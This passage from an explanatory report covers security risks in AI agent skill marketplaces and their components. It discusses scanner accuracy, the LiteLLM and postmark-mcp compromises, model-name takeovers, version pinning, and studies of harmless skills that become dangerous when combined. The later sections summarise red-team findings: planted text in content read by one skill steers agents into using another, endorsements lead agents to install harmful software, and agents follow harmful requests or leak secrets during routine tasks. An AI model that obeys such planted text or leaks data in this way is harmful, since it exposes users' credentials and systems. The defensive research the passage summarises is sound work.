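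*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a much lower rate. Its scan of 134,934 skills from three marketplaces found 82 that hid a malicious purpose behind a useful one. At the other extreme, Koc and colleagues cite an early audit by the security firm Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub.

| Source | Items examined | What was counted | Share |
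|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on three marketplaces | Flagged by the marketplace's scanners | 6.0% to 46.8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | Flagged as critical | 13.4% |
| TrendAI | 9,695 MCP servers | Mostly vulnerable | 23.3% |
| Koi, cited by Koc and colleagues | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
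| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills | Malicious, by automated verdict | 0.3% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills | Malicious and disguised | 0.06% |

Even among the rows that count only malicious skills, the highest share is about 200 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the lowest figure excludes openly offensive skills. Timing also contributes, because ClawHub deleted many bad skills between February and May while the marketplace kept growing.

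A few attackers probably explain much of the rest. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public sites and traced 81% of them to two accounts. Because one account can upload hundreds of malicious skills, the percentage on a given day depends heavily on whether an attacker has just arrived or a moderator has just deleted a batch. That percentage is a poor measure of the risk from a skill that someone picks with care.

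Choosing skills carefully may help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh. However, Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged 16% of the Skills.sh skills with more than 1,000 installations, compared with 19% overall. Popular skills may be less likely to contain outright malware, but nearly as likely to be flagged for other reasons.

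### Testing scanners against known answers

To find out how much a scanner misses, researchers need skills they already know are malicious. Guo and colleagues built a test set of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves. A real coding agent ran each candidate on an isolated system while software recorded what it did, and the team kept only those whose harmful behaviour actually occurred.

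The strongest scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of malicious skills that did their harm through code, but a far smaller share of those that did it through written instructions. The share of malicious skills that VirusTotal caught varied by 66 percentage points depending on the set of skills. It ranked near the bottom on the broader set and at the top on skills from real marketplaces, most of which belonged to one cryptocurrency-theft campaign. A scanner that catches nearly all known attacks may therefore miss many new ones.

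False-alarm rates vary just as much. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) reports that Cisco's skill scanner wrongly flagged 24% of safe skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports 55%, or 67% with an optional language model switched on, although that test included only 60 safe skills. The two tests used different skills and settings, so the figures don't contradict each other.

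A.I.G, the Tencent scanner that ClawHub uses, does much better on Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*. It caught 99.7% of risky skills and wrongly flagged 6.6% of normal ones. However, Tencent built both the scanner and the test, and the 6.6% comes from 11 mistakes in 166 skills. The false-positive rate rose to 18.7% when the scanner's language model was GPT-5.5 instead of DeepSeek v4 Flash.

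*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines skills from 13 public sources, shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Ready-made scanners raised fewer false alarms only by missing many more malicious skills. Models trained to spot malicious skills caught most of them but also flagged benign ones that looked unfamiliar.

### False alarms in a catalog of 10,000 skills

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when few of the items are malicious. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner with 95.05% recall and a 7.06% false-positive rate, which is one of the better published results. If 1.9% of the skills in a catalog of 10,000 were malicious, as in the Snyk sample, this scanner would correctly flag about 181 of the 190 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 693 of the 9,810 harmless ones.

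- The scanner catches 0.9505 × 190, or about 181 malicious skills, and misses 9.
- It wrongly flags 0.0706 × 9,810, or about 693 honest skills.
- Of the 874 flagged skills, 181 are malicious, which is about one in five.

The lower estimates of malicious skills make the ratio much worse, because the false alarms hardly change while the true finds dwindle.

| Share malicious | Malicious skills | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
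|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 190 | 181 | 9 | 693 | 21% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 29 | 1 | 704 | 4% |
| 0.06% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 706 | Under 1% |

These error rates come from a test set, and the rates in a real catalog could be higher or lower. The test's risky skills include some that are merely suspicious or badly written, and the scanner's misses were concentrated among those, so it may catch a larger share of the truly malicious ones. But attackers can run their malicious skills through a public scanner before uploading them.

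A catalog's owner has to decide what to do with the 874 flagged skills. Blocking them all would shut out 7% of honest authors. Showing a warning leaves the decision to users, and Tencent Zhuque Lab expects them to start ignoring warnings that are usually wrong. Having a person review every flag, at ten minutes each, would take about 146 hours. For a marketplace the size of ClawHub in May, one full-time reviewer would need about six months, and the catalog would change in that time.

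A company's internal catalog is much easier to review. With 100 entries and the same scanner, it would have about nine flags, which somebody could read in an afternoon. Small catalogs can therefore have a person review each flag, while large public ones have to rely on the scanner alone for most decisions.

Better scanning would also help, and the most promising approach is to run a skill and watch what it does. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a scanner that does this in a simulated environment. When something risky happens, the scanner checks whether the effect disappears with the skill switched off, and whether the advertised task needed that effect. It caught 96% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15% of safe ones, while scanners that used language models or agents to judge the same skills wrongly flagged 43% to 54% of the safe ones.

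In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, running the skills also improved detection more than scanning their code did. Both results come from papers that introduce the scanner they test, and Koc and colleagues note that this kind of testing is expensive for a whole registry. The testing also examines a single skill at a single point in time, so it can't catch skills that are harmful only in combination or that change after they pass.

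### What got past ClawHub's scanners

Scanning has not kept every malicious skill off ClawHub. After a wave of malicious uploads in early 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. ClawHub also added ClawScan and began to block skills flagged as malicious. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five malicious skills that anyone could still download.

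Two of the five skills installed software that steals data from Mac computers, and another delivered malware known from the earlier wave. The other two used people's agents to make money for their authors, one by inserting paid links into financial advice and the other through a cryptocurrency scheme. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts.

Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined or the number that ClawHub had blocked, so nobody can work out a miss rate from its report. Finding only five skills in a marketplace of tens of thousands therefore doesn't show that the checks work well, and the details of three of them are worrying. The two data-stealing skills closely resembled more than 300 that researchers had already exposed, so the scanners had failed on a familiar attack. JFrog's researchers had publicly reported another of the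 five in March, and it was still available in mid-May. It could have been removed without better scanning if someone had acted on the report.

ClawHub has since changed its scanners, so these failures may not reflect its current performance. OpenClaw's audit page used to list findings from SkillSpector and VirusTotal. It now lists SkillSpector and A.I.G, but not VirusTotal. A.I.G checks a skill's written instructions, which antivirus engines are weak at checking. But VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious in May. If ClawHub has stopped using VirusTotal, it may now be better at catching attacks on agents but worse at catching ordinary malware.

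## What happens when an approved component changes after approval?

A reviewer examines one version of a component, but the teams that rely on the approval usually install it by name alone. If a developer types `pip install litellm`, Python's standard installer fetches the newest release, which may have come out after the component was reviewed and scanned for the catalog.

### One added line in a mail server

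The simplest change is a new release from the same publisher. In September 2025, somebody published postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The email company Postmark had nothing to do with it. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that secretly blind-copied an outside server on every email an agent sent, according to Koi, the security firm that found the change. The attacker had copied the rest of the code from Postmark's real project.

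A reviewer who read all of the previous version would have found nothing malicious, but a team that then installed the package by name would still have got the blind copy.

Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September and the malicious one to no later than 17 September, which makes it doubtful that developers had come to trust the tool as part of their daily work, as Koi describes. Checking who published the package would have exposed the impostor. A researcher cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* estimated that the change may have affected 300 organisations, assuming that about a fifth of the people who downloaded the server were using it. The researcher also warned that deleting the package from npm did not delete it from users' machines.

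### How a security scanner led attackers to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives developers one interface to models from many companies. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of it without the maintainers' involvement. They gained access through Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers took a privileged access token from the project's automated build system. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. Microsoft (2026) points out that these were existing labels that people already trusted. Even a project that specified a numbered version of the add-on could now receive the attackers' code.

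LiteLLM ran Trivy during its builds to look for security problems. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the build fetched Trivy without pinning a version. The compromised scanner sent the attackers the token that LiteLLM used to publish on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Both contained malware that collected passwords and access keys. The official advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), told anyone who had run either version to assume that every credential LiteLLM could reach was exposed.

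PyPI's *Incident Report* counts over 119,000 downloads of the two releases. The first complaint arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports an exposure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its timing is more authoritative.

PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned. It compared the bad downloads with normal traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute. At that rate, there would be about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and the 119,000 bad downloads are 46% of that total. The figure is approximate because it assumes traffic was normal that morning.

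FutureSearch, the company that reported the malware, found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that use LiteLLM. Its *LiteLLM Hack* reports that 2,054 of them (88%) permitted the bad versions.

| Rule for choosing a LiteLLM version | Packages | Permitted the bad versions? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, set too high to exclude them | 383 | Yes |
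| Maximum version, set low enough | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The 88% describes what these packages allowed, so it overstates what people installed. A team that had recorded exact versions of everything in its own project was safe even if a package it used had a loose version rule. But FutureSearch counted only packages that name LiteLLM directly. Other packages depend on those, so a developer could have installed LiteLLM through an agent framework without knowing it.

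LiteLLM's maintainers had added the Trivy scanner to make their software safer, but the attackers got in through it because it ran where the publishing token was. Trivy never shipped inside LiteLLM, so a catalog that covered only the parts of finished systems would have left it out. The tools that build and inspect components also need approved versions.

### A malicious release with an official signature

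After March, LiteLLM moved to a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, and began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages of a program and everything it needs. According to LiteLLM, that pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious release, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally made public in May. Staff noticed the mistake and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories and publish malware through the official pipeline. PyPI users downloaded the malware about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to figures from the security company Wiz cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin,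 2026).

Users of the official Docker image had escaped in March because the image pinned the versions of its dependencies. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this time the Docker tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to poisoned images for a few hours. Checking the signature would not have helped, because a signature shows that a file came through the publisher's process, which the attacker controlled.

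### Model names that change hands

A model's name can also pass to a new owner. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, identifies each model by its author's account name and its own name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register that account name and upload a different model under the same identifier.

In 2025, Unit 42 showed that this problem extended to the model catalogs of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face in a few steps. The researchers found listed models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each catalog, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their computers. When they deployed the listed model, the catalog fetched their replacement and the code ran.

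Google's catalog showed a green check mark beside models it had verified as deployable, even after their authors had gone. Unit 42 gained access only to the container running the model on Google's service, and to whatever the model's endpoint could reach on Microsoft's. This was a demonstration, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. Even so, a customer who deployed a model entirely through a major company's catalog could have received a stranger's model.

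The problem is harder to notice when a model has moved. If an author transfers a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and existing software keeps working. If the author later deletes the old account and a stranger registers it, the redirect stops and requests go to the stranger's model without any interruption that users would see. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects containing names that strangers could claim. Li and Gao similarly found 304 MCP servers open to takeover.

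Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. A model can remain deployable for up to a day after its author disappears, and the scans protect only people who use Google's catalog.

### Tools that run on someone else's computer

Many MCP servers run on their publisher's machines, so the customer has no file to inspect or keep. The publisher can change the tool descriptions that guide the agent, or the code behind them, without releasing a new version.

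Suppose the complaints office approves a remote mail server whose search tool has the description "Searches the mailbox." A month later, the operator adds an instruction to include details from other messages with each search. The agent reads the new instruction the next time it connects. Nobody at the office has installed anything, and the catalog entry looks the same. Maryland requires fresh vetting when a server gains new tools, but that rule works only if somebody notices the change.

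The office's software could save a copy of the server's descriptions at approval and refuse to connect if they differ later. Someone would then have to review every rewording, including harmless ones, and the check would miss a server that kept its description but began copying mail to a third party. If the server is remote, the office has to trust the operator not to do this or get permission to run its own copy.

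### Pinning and hashes

Pinning closes most of these gaps for components that a team downloads, but a version number alone does not always guarantee the same file. The Trivy attackers moved existing version labels to different code, and a Docker label such as `latest` is meant to move. Pinning to a cryptographic hash is more reliable because the installer stops if the file no longer matches the hash.

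| What the team asks for | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A name | `litellm` | Everything, with each new release |
| A range of versions | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | Everything, with each new release below 2.0 |
| A movable label | `latest`, or a version label on GitHub | Whatever the label's owner, or a thief, points it to |
| An exact version on PyPI | `litellm==1.80.0` | Files that somebody adds in the release's first 14 days |
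| An exact version with its hash | An entry in a lock file | Nothing in the file itself |
| A remote server | A web address | Anything the operator controls |

A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package in a project, including those that other packages bring in. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed versions, leaves out the hashes and so doesn't produce a lock file. For models, Unit 42 recommends pinning to a commit, a recorded state of the model's files with its own hash. If a stranger took over the model's name, a request for the old commit should fail instead of fetching the replacement.

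The 14 days in the table come from a PyPI rule. Since July 2026, the site has refused new files for any release more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). A release can contain several files, such as one for each version of Python, and publishers used to be able to add files long after the release came out. Somebody with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI knows of no such attack. It also found that few honest publishers needed to add files this late. Of the top 15,000 packages, only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old.

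The rule doesn't address new releases, so it would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack. A hash also doesn't show that a file is safe, so a team that created its lock file on the morning of 24 March could have pinned the malware.

### What a three-day wait would have done

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the installer ignores releases younger than a set age. PyPI's guidance uses three days as its example. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, now waits three days by default. GitHub, quoted in SecurityWeek, says the delay gets users past "the window where most of these attacks live".

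The first bad LiteLLM release appeared at 10:39 UTC on Tuesday 24 March, and PyPI had quarantined it by that afternoon. An installer set to wait three days before accepting new releases would never have installed it. The same setting would have kept out the October release, but it might not have kept out the bad version of postmark-mcp. That version was out by 17 September, and Snyk records the package as missing on 25 September, so a three-day wait could have ended several days before anyone removed it.

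Waiting to install a new release protects users only if somebody else finds the problem in time. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and FutureSearch says a bug exposed the attack by making the malware launch endless copies of itself. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer. Researchers also scan new packages without waiting for victims, so detection would continue if every user adopted a cooldown, but probably more slowly.

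The drawback of waiting is that it delays urgent fixes. On Tuesday 27 October, LiteLLM publicly released a fix for a flaw that let outsiders make themselves administrators of its enterprise version. A customer who relied on public releases and applied a strict three-day wait would have stayed exposed until Friday, even though a description of the flaw was already public. Dependabot and a similar tool called Renovate avoid this by exempting security updates from the wait.

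That exemption works only when the tool can identify an update as a security fix. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attacks follow the release of a fix, whereas previously they followed the published warning, because anyone can ask an AI model to work out the flaw from the changed code. If the fix comes out before the warning, an update tool may treat it as routine and hold it back while attackers study it. LiteLLM gives no attack counts, but its reasoning is sound, and prompt, accurate labelling of security fixes becomes more important as a result.

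Rushing releases also carries risks. LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. It relaxed that rule the week of the October attack to ship fixes more often, and the attacker used two stolen accounts to start and approve the malicious release. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker had enough control to remove the rule anyway.

For most teams, a three-day wait before adopting updates, with an exemption for security fixes, is still worthwhile. Few routine updates are needed within three days, and both LiteLLM attacks were discovered within hours.

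### A list of names or a store of files

An allowlist that checked only names would have admitted both bad LiteLLM releases in March, because LiteLLM was a reputable project and would have stayed on the list throughout the attack. Google's and Microsoft's catalogs had the same weakness when they fetched models from Hugging Face by name.

A private, frozen copy protects teams even if they forget to pin a version. The catalog's owner downloads the approved release, records its hash and stores it on a server that outsiders can't change. Teams' installers can reach only that server, so a developer who types `pip install litellm` with no version number gets the newest release the owner has approved, which in March might have been 1.82.6. The October attack provides some evidence for this approach, since LiteLLM customers on its private enterprise release escaped it.

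The copy has to include everything the component depends on, or an approved agent framework will still fetch LiteLLM from the public internet. An internal server that relays the newest public release gives no more protection than a list of component names.

A frozen copy also preserves old flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes two serious flaws in LiteLLM, including a login bypass that worked on hundreds of installations reachable from the internet. A catalog that had frozen an affected version would have kept supplying it until the owner approved a replacement.

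LiteLLM's experience suggests how much work that involves. It gave the October fix to enterprise customers through a private registry three weeks before the public release. Setting up the registry was easier than the rest of the work. The company's release engineers spent most of the three weeks preparing and testing fixes for older versions, and the company struggled to make sure every affected customer had installed the fix. A catalog owner who takes a month to approve an urgent fix could leave teams more exposed than public releases with a three-day wait would.

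## Do components that are safe alone stay safe when combined?

Suppose the complaints office has pinned every component to a version that a careful reviewer has read. It now adds two skills. One reads files in a shared folder but can't access the internet. The other looks up postcodes through a web service but can't open files. The office bans any skill that can both read files and send data out, so both are allowed.

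The agent, however, can use both skills in the same task to do something neither can do alone. It can open a file with the first and put the contents into a web request with the second, which is what the office wanted to prevent.

### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026) formalizes the problem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The framework starts with a list of capabilities, which are things a system can do, and a list of joint rules. Each rule lists capabilities that together produce another. The framework also includes a forbidden set of capabilities the system must never reach.

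A system starts with a set of capabilities, A. Its closure, written cl(A), is the set we get by applying every rule whose conditions are met, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. The system is safe if its closure contains nothing from the forbidden set.

The office's example needs three capabilities: R (read files), N (send data over the network) and X (send files out). The only rule is that R and N together produce X, and X is forbidden.

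- cl({R}) = {R}. The rule also needs N, so it doesn't apply, and the file reader is safe.
- cl({N}) = {N}. The rule also needs R, so the postcode skill is safe.
- cl({R, N}) = {R, N, X}. The rule applies, so an agent with both skills is unsafe.

This is Spera's whole counterexample with the names changed. It proves that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one, so checking components separately can't guarantee a safe system, however careful the checks are.

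A common kind of dependency diagram can't show this, because each arrow links two single capabilities and means that having the first is enough to get the second. An arrow from R to X would wrongly mark the file reader as unsafe, and an arrow from N to X would do the same to the postcode skill. Without either arrow, the diagram shows the combination as safe. A designer can add an artificial node for "R and N together", but that amounts to writing a joint rule, and either way somebody has to think of the dangerous combination first.

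Spera concedes that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied this kind of combination for decades. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the framework into an established database language and calls the link between joint rules and ordinary if-then logic "classical".

A system that holds secrets has a property called non-interference if nothing that users with access to the secrets do can change what other users see. McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) that connecting two systems with this property can produce a system without it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that the property survives if there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it through another. They also found a way to connect systems that preserves the property despite feedback. Rafnsson and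 Sabelfeld found in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that a popular version of the property, which several practical programming tools enforce, can also be lost when systems are connected.

These results are hard to apply to agents because agents rely on feedback. One tool's output shapes the next call, which may go back to the same tool.

Spera's theorem doesn't show how often safe components combine badly. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6% included a step with several requirements that had to be met together. But such requirements can be ordinary, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure doesn't show how many of them lead to anything forbidden.

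### How many pairs of skills are risky?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure this on ClawHub with their SkillReact framework. Its scanner searches each skill's instructions and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using passwords or starting other programs. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities, including the file-and-network combination. The researchers set aside any skill that matched a forbidden combination by itself and paired up the rest.

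| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 1,520 | |
| Skills that pass alone | 651 | 42.8% of skills |
| Pairs of passing skills | 211,575 | |
| Pairs the scanner flags | 47,075 | 22.25% of pairs |
| Risky pairs, estimated after a human audit | About 8,567 | 4.05% of pairs |

The 22.25% is a ceiling because Wang and colleagues designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. It counts a capability if certain words appear anywhere in a skill, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can register as access to keys. Even if both capabilities are real, an agent may have no plausible reason to combine them in a task. The ceiling covers only pairs, and only these ten combinations, so it doesn't limit the danger from other combinations or larger sets.

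The team audited 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each flag before a person made the final decision. A flag counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible. Weighting the results by how common each combination was, the team estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

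One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so the share of matches that are real may differ from the share of flagged pairs that are risky. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches, of which an estimated 18.2%, or about 14,356, are real. Each risky pair has at least one real match, so on this estimate at most 14,356 pairs are risky, or 6.78% of all pairs. The 4.05% figure assumes that each pair's matches are either all real or all false, which would make 18.2% of the flagged pairs risky. The true share could be lower than 4.05% if the real matches cluster in pairs that match many combinations.

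The audit is also too weak to support a headline figure as precise as 18.2%. Its only auditor saw the models' verdicts before deciding and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The file-and-network combination accounts for 43% of all matches, but the auditor looked at only 20 examples of it and judged two to be real. If the auditor had judged four of them real instead of two, the headline figure would have been about 22.5%.

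This evidence suggests that a few percent of pairs are risky, but it doesn't support a much more precise estimate. Even that rate would matter to users, because ten skills form 45 pairs. At 4.05%, ten random skills that each passed inspection would contain about two risky pairs on average.

More than half of the skills failed on their own, which reflects how strict the rules are as well as how risky the skills are. Many useful skills need to read files and use the network. A catalog that banned every such combination would have little left, so somebody has to judge which combinations are acceptable for a given job.

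### Will an agent use what it can reach?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether risky pairs make models more likely to do harm. They asked six models to download a program from the internet and run it. The request stayed the same while the skills described in the prompt changed.

| Skills in the prompt | Models complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 trials |
| First skill of a risky pair | 12 of 18 |
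| Second skill of a risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| Both skills of a risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills, and the risky pair made no visible difference, but the choice of model made a large difference. In a separate test with three of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 issued the full command to download and run the program in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that a combination of skills determines what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether the agent uses it.

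In the control test, reading about a risky pair of skills didn't make models more willing to obey a harmful request. This is evidence against the more alarming interpretations of the 22.25%, but the test had two limits. Models complied in 17 of 18 trials before any skills were added, so skills could hardly raise the rate. The six models also had no working tools, so the test couldn't measure what happens when a pair gives an agent an ability it would otherwise lack.

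Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, found the opposite effect in tests where agents did have tools. They gave five models harmful requests in simulated homes, online services and computer systems, with and without skills written for legitimate work. The skills raised success on ordinary tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but also raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 points. In one case, an agent refused to microwave a mobile phone until it had a skill with general instructions.

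The increase seems to come partly from the skills' usefulness. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of trials with skills that suited the request, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. Most models can write the single command needed to download and run a program without help, but many of the requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests took several steps, so instructions could help more.

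However, all five models were small, and larger ones may be better at recognising harmful requests. The study also compared agents with and without skills, so it doesn't separate the effect of combining skills from the effect of having any.

### Three ways for one skill to mislead the next

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested combinations more directly with a benchmark called SCR-Bench. It covers three mechanisms:

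- In capability flow, one skill finds something and another acts on it. For example, a read-only skill might list the devices on a network and a second skill might change the settings of one that it should leave alone.
- In trust transfer, a skill that reviews software gives an endorsement, and the agent then installs something harmful that it would otherwise have rejected.
- In authorisation confusion, the agent treats advice or background information as permission. A note that a payment "appears documented" might lead it to approve the payment.

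| Mechanism | Comparison | Harmful outcomes without the combination or context | Harmful outcomes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | Second skill alone, then both skills | 1.4% | 33.6% |
| Trust transfer | No endorsement, then an endorsement | 1.1% | 83.9% |
| Authorisation confusion | Unrelated context, then related context | 15.7% | 27.0% |

For capability flow, a trial counted as harmful only if the second skill acted on the same target the first had found. The first skill alone never caused harm. The 33.6% average covers models ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

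But a model that resists one mechanism may fail completely against another. Claude Opus 4.5 had a perfect score on capability flow, but when tested on trust transfer, it installed the harmful software in all 401 trials with an endorsement and in none without one. An office that chose the model for its capability flow score would have been badly exposed to trust transfer.

The evidence for authorisation confusion is weaker than it appears in the table, because the 27.0% comes from a condition in which the agent received an ordinary task description and no output from another skill. Approvals rose to 34.0% when another skill supplied strong advice, so combining skills may account for about seven percentage points. In a subset of 52 cases, risky approvals were less common when another skill supplied plain factual findings (18.4%) than when the agent received the task description (35.1%). The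 content of another skill's output seems to matter more than whether the agent receives any.

Xie and colleagues describe the risk of a sequence of skills, which they call a path, with a simple formula:

r = a × q

Here, a is the probability that the agent follows the path during a task, and q is the probability of harm once it does. Suppose the complaints assistant copies text from the mailbox to the document store in 40% of its tasks, and 1% of those copies expose private correspondence. The risk is 0.40 × 0.01, or 0.4% per task. The office could halve it by making the assistant follow the path half as often or by catching half of the bad copies. Trust transfer is especially dangerous because an endorsement can raise both a and q, making the agent more likely to take the next step and less careful when it does.

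The formula also shows why 33.6% is a poor forecast for a real office. The researchers wrote tasks that invited the agent to use both skills. When they explicitly told it to use both, the harm rate rose only to 35.9%, which suggests that agents were already following the path about as often as they would when told to. In daily work, many possible paths may almost never occur. SCR-Bench also uses invented cases with mock files, services and approvals. It shows that these failures can happen with current models and how much the models differ, but not how often users should expect them.

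### Combinations found in real catalogs

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, a detector that searches real skills for paths along which private data could leak or a stranger's text could trigger a powerful action. It links two skills only if the agent can see the first one's output and supply the second one's input. Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labelled clean, it found 612 such paths.

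The researchers tested all 612 paths on isolated machines, with three agent programs and three models. They planted text in outside content that the first skill would read, gave the agent an ordinary task and watched whether it then used the last skill. The agent did so on an average of 79.2% of the paths, with up to two attempts at each. Wang and colleagues had found no harmful actions in 27 trials with planted instructions. Wang's trials used abstract descriptions of skills, while KnotScryer's tests used real skills chosen because data could pass between them.

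A second scanner, made by Cisco, had rated every skill safe in only 84 of the 612 paths (13.7%). It had flagged at least one skill in most of the others, but it also wrongly flagged 55% of safe skills in one of the tests described earlier. At that rate, about 80% of pairs of safe skills would contain at least one flagged skill, so a reviewer would learn very little from a flag. The flag also wouldn't identify the other skill that completed the path.

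KnotScryer's main attraction is that its list is short enough to review. Matching risk labels alone produced 829,462 links among 1,062 popular skills, while KnotScryer reported 13 paths. But those 13 are probably a small fraction of the dangerous combinations. Li and colleagues also tested 500 random links from the longer list, using the same model in three agent programs. Planted text succeeded on 40.8% of the links in one program, 7.0% in another and 1.6% in the third. Even the lowest rate would imply about 13,000 exploitable links among the popular skills.

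Switching the program that runs the agent also changed the success rate about 25-fold, with the same skills and model. A catalog that approves skills without naming the program they will run in leaves out one of the most important conditions of use.

Even a single catalog entry can contain a dangerous combination, because one MCP server often offers many tools. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. Their system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, and 8,422 (31%) involved several tools on the same server. Typically, each tool checks its own input, but one tool can prepare something that gets past another's check.

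The researchers reproduced 19 of the 20 multi-tool flaws they examined by hand. The last tool did not cause the harm by itself in any of the 19. Twenty is a small sample, and the 31% is a share of automated reports, so it doesn't measure how many servers are unsafe. The results still mean that a reviewer who tests a server one tool at a time may miss many of its flaws.

### Leaks without an attacker

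Most of these tests involve a harmful request or text planted by a stranger. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents legitimate tasks and trustworthy servers, put fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, and searched the agents' later actions for copies of them.

Some tasks required copying everything, so the researchers counted those separately. Their main measure covers tasks that an agent could finish without repeating a secret, such as writing a report on the software a project uses. Agents copied secrets across a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs, depending on the model. Some of these copies would do little damage, since moving a key from one folder to another could count, but putting a password in a report that goes to the whole department is a real leak.

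The route that data took mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4's leak rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route, and information that came through a web browser was a particular problem. When Li and colleagues considered each factor separately, the type of route accounted for 62.2% of the variation in leaks and the model for 32.0%.

This seems to conflict with SkillReact, where the results depended mostly on the model. That is probably because SkillReact gave its models an openly harmful request, which some were willing to carry out and others refused. An agent writing a routine report receives no harmful request. It leaks a password because the password was in the material it read, so training models to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent the leak.

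Better instructions reduced the leak rate to 0.3% in the most successful case, but general reminders had a modest effect at most, and results varied between models. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and haven't yet compared them with records from real companies, so the rates may differ in ordinary offices.

### Fifty approved tools

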